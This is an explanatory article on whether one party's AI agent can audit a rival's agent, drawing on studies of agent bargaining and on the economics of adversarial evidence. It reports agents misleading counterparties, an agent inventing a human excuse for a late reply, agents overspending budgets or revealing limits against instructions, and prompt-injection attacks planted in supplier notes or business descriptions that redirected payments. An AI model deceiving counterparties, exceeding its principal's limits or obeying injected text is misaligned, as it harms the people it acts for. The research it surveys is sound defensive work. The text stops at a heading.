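# AI agents auditing AI agents owned by rival parties

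## What does it mean for one party's AI agent to audit another's?

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that works through a task in steps. It plans, acts through tools such as email or a payment system, reads the result and continues. Companies and consumers now use such agents to buy, sell and negotiate, and the agent at the other end of a deal often works for someone who wants the opposite outcome. Neither owner can look inside the other's system, but each can have its own agent check what the other's agent claims, does and delivers. It is an open question whether such checks can replace an overseer both sides trust, and economics, accounting and security engineering are as relevant to it as AI research.

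Suppose a firm needs a software module to open the documents its customers upload. The firm's purchasing agent finds a supplier, whose sales agent quotes a price and says the module passed a security test. The firm wants a cheap, secure module, while the supplier wants to make the sale at a good price. If the test went badly, covered an older version, or never took place, the supplier gains as long as the purchasing agent doesn't find out.

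A *principal* is the person or organisation an agent acts for. In this purchase, the firm is the purchasing agent's principal and the supplier is the sales agent's. Each principal and its agent together are the other side's *counterparty*. If the firm tells its purchasing agent (or a separate one) to investigate the security claim, that agent is an *auditing agent*, an AI agent that checks another agent's claims, records or conduct. Because the two principals' interests conflict, the check is a *rival audit*. If the two agents disagree about the result, a *judge*, which may be a person, a court, a platform or another model, decides between their claims.

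An audit by a rival's agent would have to replace *trusted oversight*, which means checking by a party that has enough access to find faults, the authority to act on them, and either no stake in the outcome or the same stake as the people it protects. A familiar example is a public safety inspector who has the right to enter a factory and the power to close it.

### What there is to check

Before the deal, the auditing agent has only a claim to examine. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The checker must also be able to obtain those records. These conditions were written for claims about agents, but they apply to a software component with little change.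 The claim "It passed a security test" meets none of them. The firm could check a claim that release 4.2 of the component produced no finding rated severe when a named laboratory tested it in March against a published list of attacks, and that the laboratory will send the buyer its full results.

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim in that form: the records support it, contradict it, or leave it undecidable. If the claim is undecidable, the auditor names the missing record. One authentic severe finding for release 4.2 is enough to contradict the supplier's claim. To support it, the firm needs grounds to believe that the results are complete, which is much harder when the supplier controls what the firm receives.

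Even a true test result can mislead. Zhao gives the example of CatchBench, a benchmark for methods that spot agents with more privileges than their tasks need. One set of rules scored 0.654 overall on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both misses and false alarms. A trivial rule that flags every case scored 0.601. The first set's scores ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across six data sources, and on two of them it did slightly worse than flagging everything. A sales agent could truthfully quote only the 0.961. Zhao therefore advises buyers to ask vendors for results for each data source, a trivial baseline for comparison, and the version tested. Even with a good answer, a buyer won't know how the product will perform in a new setting.

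While the deal is under way, the audit checks the other agent's conduct. The MACH Alliance, an industry association for business software, describes a prototype in *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else's* (2026). In it, a fictional retailer's agent needs 100 tents and may pay up to $94 each, a figure it must keep secret. Four supplier agents can fill the order. The buying agent verifies credentials before it opens any negotiation, so it never contacts the supplier with the best listed prices, whose credentials fail. Once talks start, software on both sides enforces the rules, for instance by rejecting a counter-offer made after the deal has closed.

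Checks like these catch rule-breaking but not a poor bargain. In an early version with no competitive supplier, the buying agent settled at an average of $91.88 and paid the full $94 in 3 of 20 runs. All of these prices were within the buyer's policy. The developers noticed the pattern only because they ran the same negotiation many times and looked at the spread of outcomes, which a firm can't do with a live supplier. A valid credential also doesn't show that a supplier's agent is bargaining honestly. Testing that requires experiments.

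The prototype covers the process from search to payment but doesn't include inspecting the tents. Delivered work needs a separate check. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) analyse a procurement agent that matches purchase orders against invoices and goods receipts and flags discrepancies. The faults they consider include a duplicate invoice with altered payee details and an instruction hidden in a supplier's note that stops the agent from flagging a discrepancy. Hidden instructions matter especially in audits between rivals, because the counterparty writes much of what the auditing agent reads.

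Before the software component is delivered, the purchasing agent has only the sales agent's account of a test someone else ran. After delivery, it can install the module in an isolated environment and run the attacks itself, but by then the firm has signed the contract and often paid, so it has less leverage.

### Where a firm's own oversight stops

The firm would need none of this if it could supervise the sales agent the way it supervises its own. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, defines oversight as keeping enough visibility over agent activity that the humans responsible can interpret it and intervene. Inside one organisation, staff can do both, at least in principle, by reading the agent's logs, narrowing its permissions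 and switching it off.

Neither inspection nor intervention works across the organisation's boundary. The firm cannot examine the design, configuration or running state of the supplier's agent, which Reid and colleagues call cross-organisational opacity. Each company keeps its own logs, identity systems and monitoring, and without shared infrastructure nobody can combine them into one account of what happened. Intervention fails because once an agent has committed its principal to a deal, the principal can't withdraw alone. It needs the other side's cooperation, a dispute process or a court, all of which move at human speed.

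Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that mistakenly authorises its procurement agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then corrects the limit to $10,000 partway through several days of negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The original mistake was entirely the buyer's, and the buyer could easily have reversed an internal transaction. But another organisation has already relied on the agreement, so the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

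How much anyone can do about a fault depends on what rules bind the two agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum governance the interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who sets common rules | Basis of trust | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, which governs every agent | Direct knowledge of where each agent comes from | That organisation, across the whole system |
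| Federated governance | Several organisations by agreement, or a platform that sets terms for all of them | A shared framework or mediator | Each organisation on its own agents; the framework on what passes between them |
| Open environments | No central authority; some participants adopt shared standards voluntarily | Verification, or no trust at all | Each organisation on its own agents; beyond that, only collective action |

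Rival audits rarely arise under singular governance, though Reid and colleagues note that divisions or teams within one business can also have divergent interests. The software purchase belongs in one of the other tiers, and which one matters a lot to the firm. On a marketplace with agreed terms, the operator could require every seller to state security claims in a checkable form, hold payments for a cooling-off period, name an arbitrator, and suspend a sales agent that breaks the rules. The purchasing agent could then report its findings to the operator or arbitrator, who could act on them.

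If the same purchasing agent finds the same supplier on the open internet, it has no operator to complain to. The firm can cap what its agent may spend, demand verification, or decline to deal. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to assume that any unknown counterparty may be hostile, even if it seems cooperative at first, because a hostile party can easily fake good behaviour for a while. They also point out that organisations choose to enter this tier. A firm that dislikes those terms can keep its agents on governed platforms.

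### How far agents already deal with each other

Having an AI agent negotiate for one side of a deal is well established. Pactum, whose agents negotiate with suppliers on behalf of large buyers, lists more than 50 enterprises as customers, including Honeywell and Walmart, with $55 billion of spending under its management. PYMNTS's July 2026 trade-press article *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* describes binding terms in the supplier deals that AI negotiators handle for Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone. However, Reid and colleagues found in August 2026 that Pactum's agents were still negotiating with humans in their work for Walmart. They found much the same in freight, where agents acting for shippers and logistics companies negotiate rates with carriers who are mostly people.

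Consumers have also started to delegate purchases to AI agents. Reid and colleagues record that Mastercard launched its Agent Pay service in Australia in January 2026. Holders of certain Commonwealth Bank and Westpac cards can now authorise an AI agent to complete a purchase. The merchant and the banks on both sides can recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, carried out the transaction, but the service gives the buyer no way to check the seller. Retailers are building their own agents too. Walmart describes a company-wide set for customers, staff, partners and developers, along with integrations with ChatGPT and Gemini.

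Agents have also traded with each other on a small scale. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a week in December 2025 when the company's model Claude bought and sold personal belongings for employees in its San Francisco office. The agents closed 186 deals, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* puts the number of participants at 69, each with a $100 budget. The buyers' and sellers' interests conflicted, but one company employed every principal and ran every agent. In Reid and colleagues' terms, the market was under singular governance, and a cheated employee could have raised the problem with a colleague in person. The experiment is good evidence that agents can close deals with each other, but weak evidence about what happens when the two owners are strangers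 with real money at stake.

Buying the software component with an agent on each side and no common owner is still slightly ahead of ordinary practice. Reid and colleagues call two-sided supplier negotiation a near-term extension of a working system, which seems right, since agents already handle much of the buying side.

### Motive, access and authority

A buyer's agent does not qualify as an auditor by the standards of the accounting profession. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the professional codes require an auditor to be free of compromising interests and treat independence as a yes-or-no matter. They propose grading independence instead. On the part of their scale that covers who controls the auditor, self-review scores 0, a second team in the same reporting line scores 1, and an outside organisation that the audited party pays scores 2. The top score of 3 goes to an auditor who has enforceable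 rights of access and whom a third party, such as a regulator or an insurer, appoints and pays.

The firm's purchasing agent fits awkwardly on that scale. The supplier doesn't pay for it, so it avoids the conflict of interest that limits a hired outside auditor to a 2. But the firm is a party to the deal and has a financial stake in the result, and it has no enforceable access unless the supplier agrees to grant it.

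Trusted oversight depends on the overseer's motives, access and authority. The firm has a strong motive to find flaws in the component that would hurt it, at least before it pays. It also gains from alleging flaws that don't exist, if that brings the price down, and gains little from finding a flaw that would harm only the supplier's other customers. Before delivery, it can see only the sales agent's messages and whatever documents the supplier chooses to share. It can refuse to buy, withhold payment or sue under the contract, but it can't order the supplier to repair the component or recall it from everyone else who uses it.

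Ghanem and Al-Bander's work on a closely related question suggests that a strong motive cannot make up for poor access. They grade an audit by its weakest element, arguing that anyone who wants an undeserved clean opinion needs to defeat only one safeguard. On their scale, even an audit by a regulator's own appointee scores zero overall if the appointee's tools run on the same AI model as the audited system and the evidence consists of that system's own reports. They also reserve the final opinion for a named human with the power to withhold it, so an auditing agent could gather evidence for the firm, but a person there would have to decide whether to issue the opinion.

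The elements they grade differ slightly from motive, access and authority, and their rule may be too strict for commerce, where a missing element can be supplied by other means. For example, a contract can give the buyer's agent a right to the laboratory's results, and a marketplace can act on what the agent finds. Rival audits therefore raise the questions of which of motive, access and authority a rival supplies simply by being a rival, and whether contracts, platforms and courts can supply the rest without in effect reintroducing a trusted overseer.

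## How honest are AI agents when they bargain with each other?

A purchasing agent that asks a sales agent about a security test has to decide how much to believe the answer. Bargaining experiments give some idea of the risks, because the researchers know the true facts on both sides and can compare them with what the agents write. In these experiments, lying, believing a lie and losing money turn out to be quite separate.

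In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) studied all three. They had pairs of agents haggle over cheap everyday goods such as rice, soap and canned tuna, and varied how much each agent knew about the other.

### Haggling over a bag of rice

Each agent has a *reservation price*, the worst price at which it would still deal. Suppose a seller can get $1.00 for a kilo of rice on the open market, while a buyer would have to pay $2.00 there. Both gain by trading with each other at any price in between, and the dollar between their reservation prices is the surplus they divide. At $1.50, each gains 50 cents. Miceli-Barone and colleagues use this equal split as their benchmark. It is also the Nash bargaining solution for this game, the price that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. At $1.80, the seller gains 80 cents and the buyer 20, so the seller gains 60 cents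 more, or 0.6 of the surplus.

A negotiation lasts up to six rounds. In each round, both agents submit a price and a free-text message at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. If they never trade, both get nothing.

In the four information conditions, both agents knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other's limit still knew its possible range. For rice, the seller's limit fell between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so a worthwhile deal always existed. The researchers ran 80 trials per condition with each of five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The same model always played both sides.

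### Misleading, believed, and no richer for it

GPT-5.2 also judged honesty. It had access to the whole conversation and both true limits, and it scored the informed agent from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means an outright lie, 1 a misleading but technically true statement, 2 withholding information without lying, and 4 helping the other side even to its own disadvantage. The judge scored the uninformed agent's credulity on a similar scale, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 4 means trusting them completely. Miceli-Barone and colleagues note that words like "lying" and "believing" are metaphors here and don't imply that the models have intentions.

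When only one side knew both sides' limits, the informed agents' average honesty score was between 1.01 and 1.26 for all five models. According to this judge, they seldom lied outright but constantly misled. In one negotiation, a seller whose limit was $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. The uninformed agents' average credulity score was between 2.25 and 2.69, so they leaned towards accepting claims they could not check.

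The exact scores are somewhat uncertain. A second judge, Zhipu's GLM 5.2, recorded outright lies more often, although the two judges ranked the experiments almost identically. The only human check was by one author, who scored twenty trials. Both judges rated Claude Opus 4.7 the least honest model. In one trial, its seller claimed a minimum price about $1 above the real one.

Surprisingly, the uninformed side captured most of the surplus with all five models, whereas standard bargaining theory predicts that the better-informed side will. Uninformed buyers took between 58% and 70%, and uninformed sellers between 62% and 68%. In the example with limits of $1.00 and $2.00, an uninformed buyer running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have paid about $1.30. These figures come from the prices, so they don't depend on any judge.

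The opening offers largely explain this. A buyer that knows only that the seller's limit is somewhere between $1.20 and $2.10 tends to open near $1.20. If the true limit is $1.80, the buyer has unknowingly bid far below anything the seller could accept. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in 66–71% of trials, compared with 5–7% when both sides knew everything. The informed agents made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more, perhaps because they could see that a deal was possible. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this to the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that weakness in bargaining can be a strength.

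They also reran the GPT-5.2 negotiations without messages, so that the agents saw only each other's prices. The uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half, while the uninformed seller's hardly changed. The informed seller therefore did better without messages, which means its misleading messages had not been earning it anything.

A credulous auditing agent can harm its owner. A rice buyer who believes a false story about the seller's costs can still get a good price by making low offers. But if the agent of a firm buying a software component believes a false test result, the firm gets an insecure module, however hard the agent bargained on price.

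### What training for profit does

A company that sells through an agent has a reason to train it to make more money. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. The reward was the agent's own share of the surplus and included no term for deception.

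Training the buyer shifted the price in its favour by 0.45 of the surplus in the condition it had trained for. Training the seller shifted the price the other way by 0.35 or 0.47, depending on the training method. With the more effective method, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. Training also reduced honesty, by 0.35 points for the buyer and by up to 0.72 for the seller. A model trained to play both roles against itself closed fewer deals, and the two sides' combined gains fell by up to 0.14 of the available surplus.

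The trained buyer and seller gained their price advantages in different ways. Without messages, almost all of the buyer's advantage disappeared, which suggests it came from what the buyer wrote. The seller kept its advantage without messages, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal dropped from 63% to 2.5%. In an example from the model trained on both roles, the messages were nearly the same bland pleasantries as before training and only the offers had become more extreme, so an auditor reading that conversation for signs of deceit would have found very little.

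This result comes from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Before training, that model didn't show the advantage for the uninformed side that the larger models did. The loss of honesty persisted when the researchers had the trained agents bargain over much more expensive goods. It would be very useful to know whether a frontier model also becomes less honest when a company tunes it on the company's sales figures.

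### Some models lie more, and price talk brings it out

Agents in real markets will usually face a different model, not a copy of themselves. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) set 13 models against each other in negotiation cases from business-school courses, each lasting six rounds. Lie rates differed widely. They were about 11% for Grok-4 and 16% for Grok-3, compared with 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Grok-4 and Grok-3 still negotiated competitively.

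The subject of the negotiation mattered at least as much as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23% when the agents negotiated several issues, such as salary, start date and location, and 50% when they negotiated only price. For o4-mini-high, the rate rose from 6% to 47%. Zhu, Cui and colleagues suggest that claims made in price negotiations are harder to verify because they are mostly about costs, urgency and other offers. If they are right, agents lie more in the negotiations that an auditing agent would find harder to check. But they didn't vary verifiability separately, and haggling over a fixed sum differs from a job negotiation in other ways.

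In these contests, the agent that lied more than its opponent tended to take a larger share of the surplus, by an estimated 3.23 percentage points for each one-unit difference in lie rate. If a unit is the difference between never lying and always lying, as the reported rates suggest, that is a small gain. It is also only a correlation, and a model that lies more may take more because it bargains harder. This result and the rice experiment provide little evidence that lying wins these negotiations.

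Some false statements have no apparent commercial purpose. In Anthropic's Project Deal, an office market where Claude agents traded employees' belongings, one agent explained a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects the model had slipped into playing a human on the internet. An auditing agent that caught this falsehood would have learned nothing about the goods.

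### What a weaker agent costs its owner

An agent can lose money in a negotiation even when neither side lies. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. The researchers set the budget at five levels, from 20% below wholesale to 20% above retail.

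In mismatched pairs, buyers with the weaker agent paid 1–2% more than in a baseline where the strong model DeepSeek-R1 played both sides. Sellers with the weaker agent took in 7–14% less. The choice of seller model generally affected prices far more than the choice of buyer model.

Agents also broke their own principals' limits. Qwen2.5-7B, the worst of the nine, bought over budget at an overall rate of 11.8%, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. Some sellers agreed to prices below cost. These models are all from 2025 or earlier. Ordinary software can block a payment above a fixed cap, so this is probably the easiest of the failures to prevent.

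Overpayment is more worrying for anyone hoping to use agents as auditors. When given a generous budget, several buyer agents paid more than the retail price. Typically, the seller asked for the budget early and the buyer disclosed it, despite being instructed not to unless necessary. The seller then made an offer near that figure, and the buyer accepted. The buyer could have noticed the problem without seeing the seller's records by comparing the offer with the retail price in its own instructions.

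Project Deal tested bargaining between AI agents with real goods. Anthropic ran four parallel markets, three of them only for research, and employees carried out the trades from the fourth. In two of the four, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

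The participants mostly didn't notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. This was a small group of volunteers from one company, and tastes in second-hand goods vary. Still, an owner who can't tell that the agent got a poor deal has no reason to complain or look for a better agent.

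Telling an agent to be tougher didn't help much either. In Project Deal, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices those sellers had set. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the *Financial Times*, describes a later trial, in September, in which Anthropic employees' agents traded books from ranked wish lists. Agents told to be hard-nosed did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books lower on their owners' lists so that every participant would get one.

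Agents that give up some of their principals' interests to keep everyone happy are pleasant in an office book swap, but they would be a problem in a rival audit because they have lost part of the motive that was supposed to make them useful.

### When the message is an instruction

An agent's language model receives its owner's instructions and the other side's messages as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which text it should obey. The other side can exploit this by writing text that looks like an order from the agent's owner or from the system it runs on. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. It differs from lying because the attacker aims to change what the agent is trying to do, rather than convince it of anything about the goods.

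*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in a simulated market built at Microsoft, where assistant agents shopped on behalf of customers and service agents sold for restaurants and building contractors. The researchers planted manipulative text in some businesses' descriptions. Some of it was ordinary dishonest advertising, such as fake awards, invented reviews and scare stories about competitors. Other text posed as a system instruction to choose that business or avoid the others.

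The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the manipulation tactics. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, but under the strongest injection the manipulating restaurant received an average of 1.6 out of a possible 3 payments. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, injected instructions often redirected every payment to the manipulator. Fake awards and invented reviews also worked well on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

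A rival's agent can attempt prompt injection in the middle of a conversation. 凤凰网 describes more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, run by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, over matters such as job contracts and leases. In one, an agent used prompt injection to try to make the other disclose private information. People can also influence agents through plain persuasion. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), employees goaded a Claude-based shopkeeper into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

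An auditing agent is more exposed to hidden instructions than a bargaining agent, because a more thorough audit involves reading more of the other side's material. A supplier could use a test report, a log file or a code comment to hide an instruction to return a clean result. A spending cap protects the firm's money, but there is no equivalent cap on an agent's judgment that a test report looks complete.

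An agent that resists manipulation can still choose carelessly. Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received. GPT-4.1 was the least biased, and even in its best case it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted nearly all the manipulation, took the first offer every time in some conditions. More choice generally made outcomes worse. When searches returned 100 results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found.

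### Bargaining is not auditing

None of these experiments tested an agent with orders to verify the other side's claims and the means to do it.

| Experiment | Lying | Believing false claims | Losing money | What an agent could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Scored by a judge model | Scored by a judge model | Measured | Nothing beyond the other side's offers and messages |
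| Zhu, Cui and colleagues | Measured | Not measured | Measured | Nothing beyond the other side's messages |
| Zhu, Sun and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Measured | The price against the retail price and its own limit |
| Anthropic, Project Deal | Not measured | Not measured | Measured | Nothing; people saw the goods only at the handover |
| Bansal and colleagues | Written by the researchers | Inferred from payments | Measured | Nothing beyond what the businesses said |

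The shopping agents in the Microsoft market could search, exchange messages and pay, but they could not check whether a restaurant had really won the award it advertised. The models that resisted the fake awards were therefore discounting or ignoring the claims rather than verifying them. This works well against fake credentials, but it would equally penalize a restaurant with a real award, and an auditor has to be able to tell real awards from fake ones.

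So the evidence on credulity comes from a rather artificial setup in which agents could only trust or distrust. A buyer's agent that can ask the testing laboratory for its results, or run the tests itself, might do much better. It might also accept the first document it receives, as the shopping agents did with proposals. Someone should test this, and adapting one of the existing markets wouldn't be hard.

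### How suspicious should an agent be?

Two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking said the company had sought advice from law firms on how lawyers serve a client while keeping the outcome fair, according to 凤凰网's October account of the *Financial Times* story. Anthropic declined to comment. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of the same story, describes the problem as being loyal to a client without overriding the other side.

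The company is also weighing how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation and how wary it should be of an AI opponent. One person said the company wants agents to be sceptical without becoming paranoid. The credulity scores suggest that current agents aren't yet sceptical enough. But an agent that rejects every claim it can't confirm will turn down honest suppliers as well as dishonest ones.

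Lawyers are a sensible model for an agent that has to be loyal to one side and still deal honestly with the other. But a lawyer who lies to the other side risks being disciplined or disbarred. An agent has no career to lose, so any penalty would have to fall on its principal or the company that built it.

Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. If the other side's agent could read that document, it could check what the user's agent had authority to agree to before relying on a deal. The document wouldn't show whether the user's agent was telling the truth about the goods.

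## Why might a rival be a useful checker, and when will it bother to check?

A buyer's agent is biased in a predictable direction because it has an incentive to find whatever is wrong with the supplier's product. Since the 1980s, economists have studied whether a decision-maker can use that kind of bias. The answer depends largely on whether the parties are making *verifiable claims*, which a party can withhold but can't fake because the other side can check them. A laboratory's signed test report qualifies if the buyer can confirm the signature, but a bare assertion such as "Our module is very secure" does not.

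In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that competition between parties with verifiable information can bring out everything relevant, depending on how sophisticated the decision-maker is and how sharply the parties' interests conflict.

### What a careful buyer learns from silence

We start with the supplier alone. A laboratory has tried ten attacks on the software module, and the supplier knows how many succeeded. The supplier can show the firm the whole report or withhold it. The more successful attacks the firm expects, the less it will pay.

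A supplier whose module withstood all ten attacks will show the report, so a firm that sees no report can rule out a perfect score. A supplier whose module failed against one attack is then the best of those still silent, and it would rather show its report than be grouped with worse ones. The same reasoning applies to a supplier whose module failed against two, and so on, until only the worst has nothing to gain by showing its report. Economists call this *unravelling*. A firm that can follow the reasoning learns the result without a rival's help, which is why Milgrom and Roberts concluded that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed.

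In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested unravelling in laboratory experiments and found that real people were not suspicious enough of missing information. Senders took advantage by sometimes withholding it. When participants learned after each round what senders had withheld, behaviour moved slowly towards full disclosure, but a firm rarely gets such feedback from a supplier. The AI agents that haggled over rice also tended to trust, though that experiment didn't test how they interpret silence.

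Unravelling can also fail because the supplier may have no report to show. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that truth-telling stops being an equilibrium once the receiver is unsure what the sender knows. A supplier with a terrible result can withhold it and look like one that never commissioned a test.

### How a rival can rescue a naive arbitrator

Now suppose the firm has bought the module and is in a dispute over it. A marketplace arbitrator must set a refund of $1,000 for each attack that works, and three of the ten attacks do. The laboratory has given both sides a signed record of each attack. The arbitrator knows nothing about security and does not know how to interpret a missing record.

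If the supplier shows only its seven good records, the arbitrator might decide that nothing is wrong and award no refund. The firm then gains $3,000 by producing the other three. If the firm shows only those three, the arbitrator might decide that every attack works and award $10,000. The supplier then saves $7,000 by producing its seven. Any mistake the arbitrator could make costs one side money, and that side has the records to correct it. The arbitrator therefore learns the truth without having to understand software or see through either side's tactics.

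Milgrom and Roberts found that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. This is the best economic argument for rival audits, and proposals for AI debate before a weaker judge rely on a similar idea. But if the parties' interests are not opposed enough, competition does not generally protect an unsophisticated decision-maker.

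The argument also depends on both sides having the evidence. Before the firm signs the contract, only the supplier has the laboratory's results, so nobody else can correct its account. A competing supplier would gladly do so, but it probably hasn't tested the module.

### Whose silence should count against them?

Often neither side in a dispute can prove its case. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares two ways of settling such disputes. In the adversarial procedure, the parties make their cases to an impartial arbitrator. In the inquisitorial procedure, the arbitrator investigates alone. Shin assumed that the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, and still found the adversarial procedure strictly better. Its advantage comes from allocating the burden of proof well, so that the arbitrator learns something even when neither side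 proves its case.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a module is equally likely to be sound or faulty. The supplier keeps the test records, so if the module is sound, it can prove this 80% of the time. If the module is faulty, the buyer can prove this only 30% of the time. Proof is therefore missing for 20% of sound modules and 70% of faulty ones, so a module with no proof either way has a 70/90, or about 78%, chance of being faulty. The arbitrator should therefore rule against a supplier that fails to prove its module sound.

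That rule gives the wrong answer only when a sound module's supplier lacks proof, which happens in 10% of all cases. A neutral investigator who finds the proof 55% of the time (the average of the two sides) has to guess in the other 45%, and so gets 22.5% of all cases wrong. In this simple version, the rule's advantage disappears if the two sides are equally likely to have proof. A marketplace has good reason to put the burden of proof on a side that keeps all the records, which is usually the software supplier.

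### Two advocates or one investigator

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason why two partisans may search harder for evidence than one neutral investigator. The argument assumes that the decision-maker can't observe how hard anyone searches and can pay people only according to the final decision.

Suppose one search looks for evidence in the buyer's favour and another looks for evidence in the supplier's favour, and each costs 2 and succeeds 40% of the time. Evidence for only one side decides the case, but evidence for both sides cancels out.

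A neutral investigator who earns a bonus only when the evidence decides the case has little incentive to do a second search, because it may cancel out what the first one found. One search produces a decisive result 40% of the time, and two searches produce one 48% of the time. If each search costs 2, the bonus must be at least 25 to justify the second, which adds only 8 percentage points. The investigator's expected pay is then 12, while the two searches cost 4.

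Advocates are cheaper. Each earns a bonus only if its own side wins, which happens 24% of the time, when it finds evidence and its opponent doesn't. A bonus of about 8.3 covers the cost of searching, so the two advocates' expected pay totals 4. In a rival audit, nobody has to design the bonus, because the buyer and the supplier already stand to gain or lose money depending on the result.

The gap closes if the decision-maker can pay for evidence directly. A reward of 5 for each verified finding would get a neutral investigator to search both sides for an expected payment of 4. Third parties can verify many findings in software security, so the case for advocates is probably weaker there than in a courtroom. An AI investigator can still shirk, because the company that pays for its computing time can save money by limiting its search.

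### Rivals against neutral investigators in the laboratory

*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2010) tested both procedures on people. In the adversarial version, two opposed parties controlled the evidence and the judge stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the judge ran the fact-finding and the parties were only witnesses with a stake in the outcome.

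The inquisitorial procedure was better at revealing a damaging fact and reaching the right decision when only the party who deserved to lose knew about the fact, but the adversarial procedure was better at both when the party who deserved to win had a clue about it.

Rival audits have a serious weakness when the auditor doesn't know what evidence exists. If the supplier's files contain a failed security test that the firm's agent doesn't know about, the agent won't know to ask for it, and a neutral investigator with the power to question the supplier would do better. A list of every test the laboratory ran on the module, even without the results, could reverse that, because the firm could then demand the report that the supplier left out.

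Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, looked at the cases in which the decisive facts never came out. Their decision-makers did not draw the inferences that Shin's theory assumes, and those in the adversarial procedure were more likely to divide the stake equally. Splitting the difference is a poor rule when one side is wrong, and it rewards extreme claims. A marketplace that wants the benefit of Shin's argument should probably write the burden of proof into its rules rather than leave the inference to the judge.

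### When one side can afford more evidence

Splitting the difference between two sides also favours whichever side can produce more evidence. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) treated the adversarial procedure as an estimate based on the most favourable evidence from each side, and the inquisitorial procedure as an average of all the evidence. The parties know more than a neutral investigator, but the investigator has no reason to select evidence that favours one side. They found that neither procedure is better in every case.

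Suppose a module's true security score is 70, and individual test results are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 5. The supplier runs 100 tests and submits the best result, which is about 82.5 on average. The buyer has the resources for only 5 tests and submits the worst result, about 64.2 on average. A judge who takes the midpoint gets 73.4, so the supplier has gained more than three points just by running more tests. A judge who knew how many tests each side had run could correct for this, which is a good reason to require both sides to report the number.

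Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, reached a similar conclusion about money. In their model, the adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost. But each party's wealth limits what it can spend on investigating, which can produce large inequalities and make the inquisitorial procedure better overall. AI agents may reduce this problem by making investigation cheaper for everyone, but they won't remove it if large suppliers can buy better models and more computing time than their customers. The experiments with mismatched bargaining agents suggest that the weaker side may not notice its disadvantage.

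### The cost of arguing

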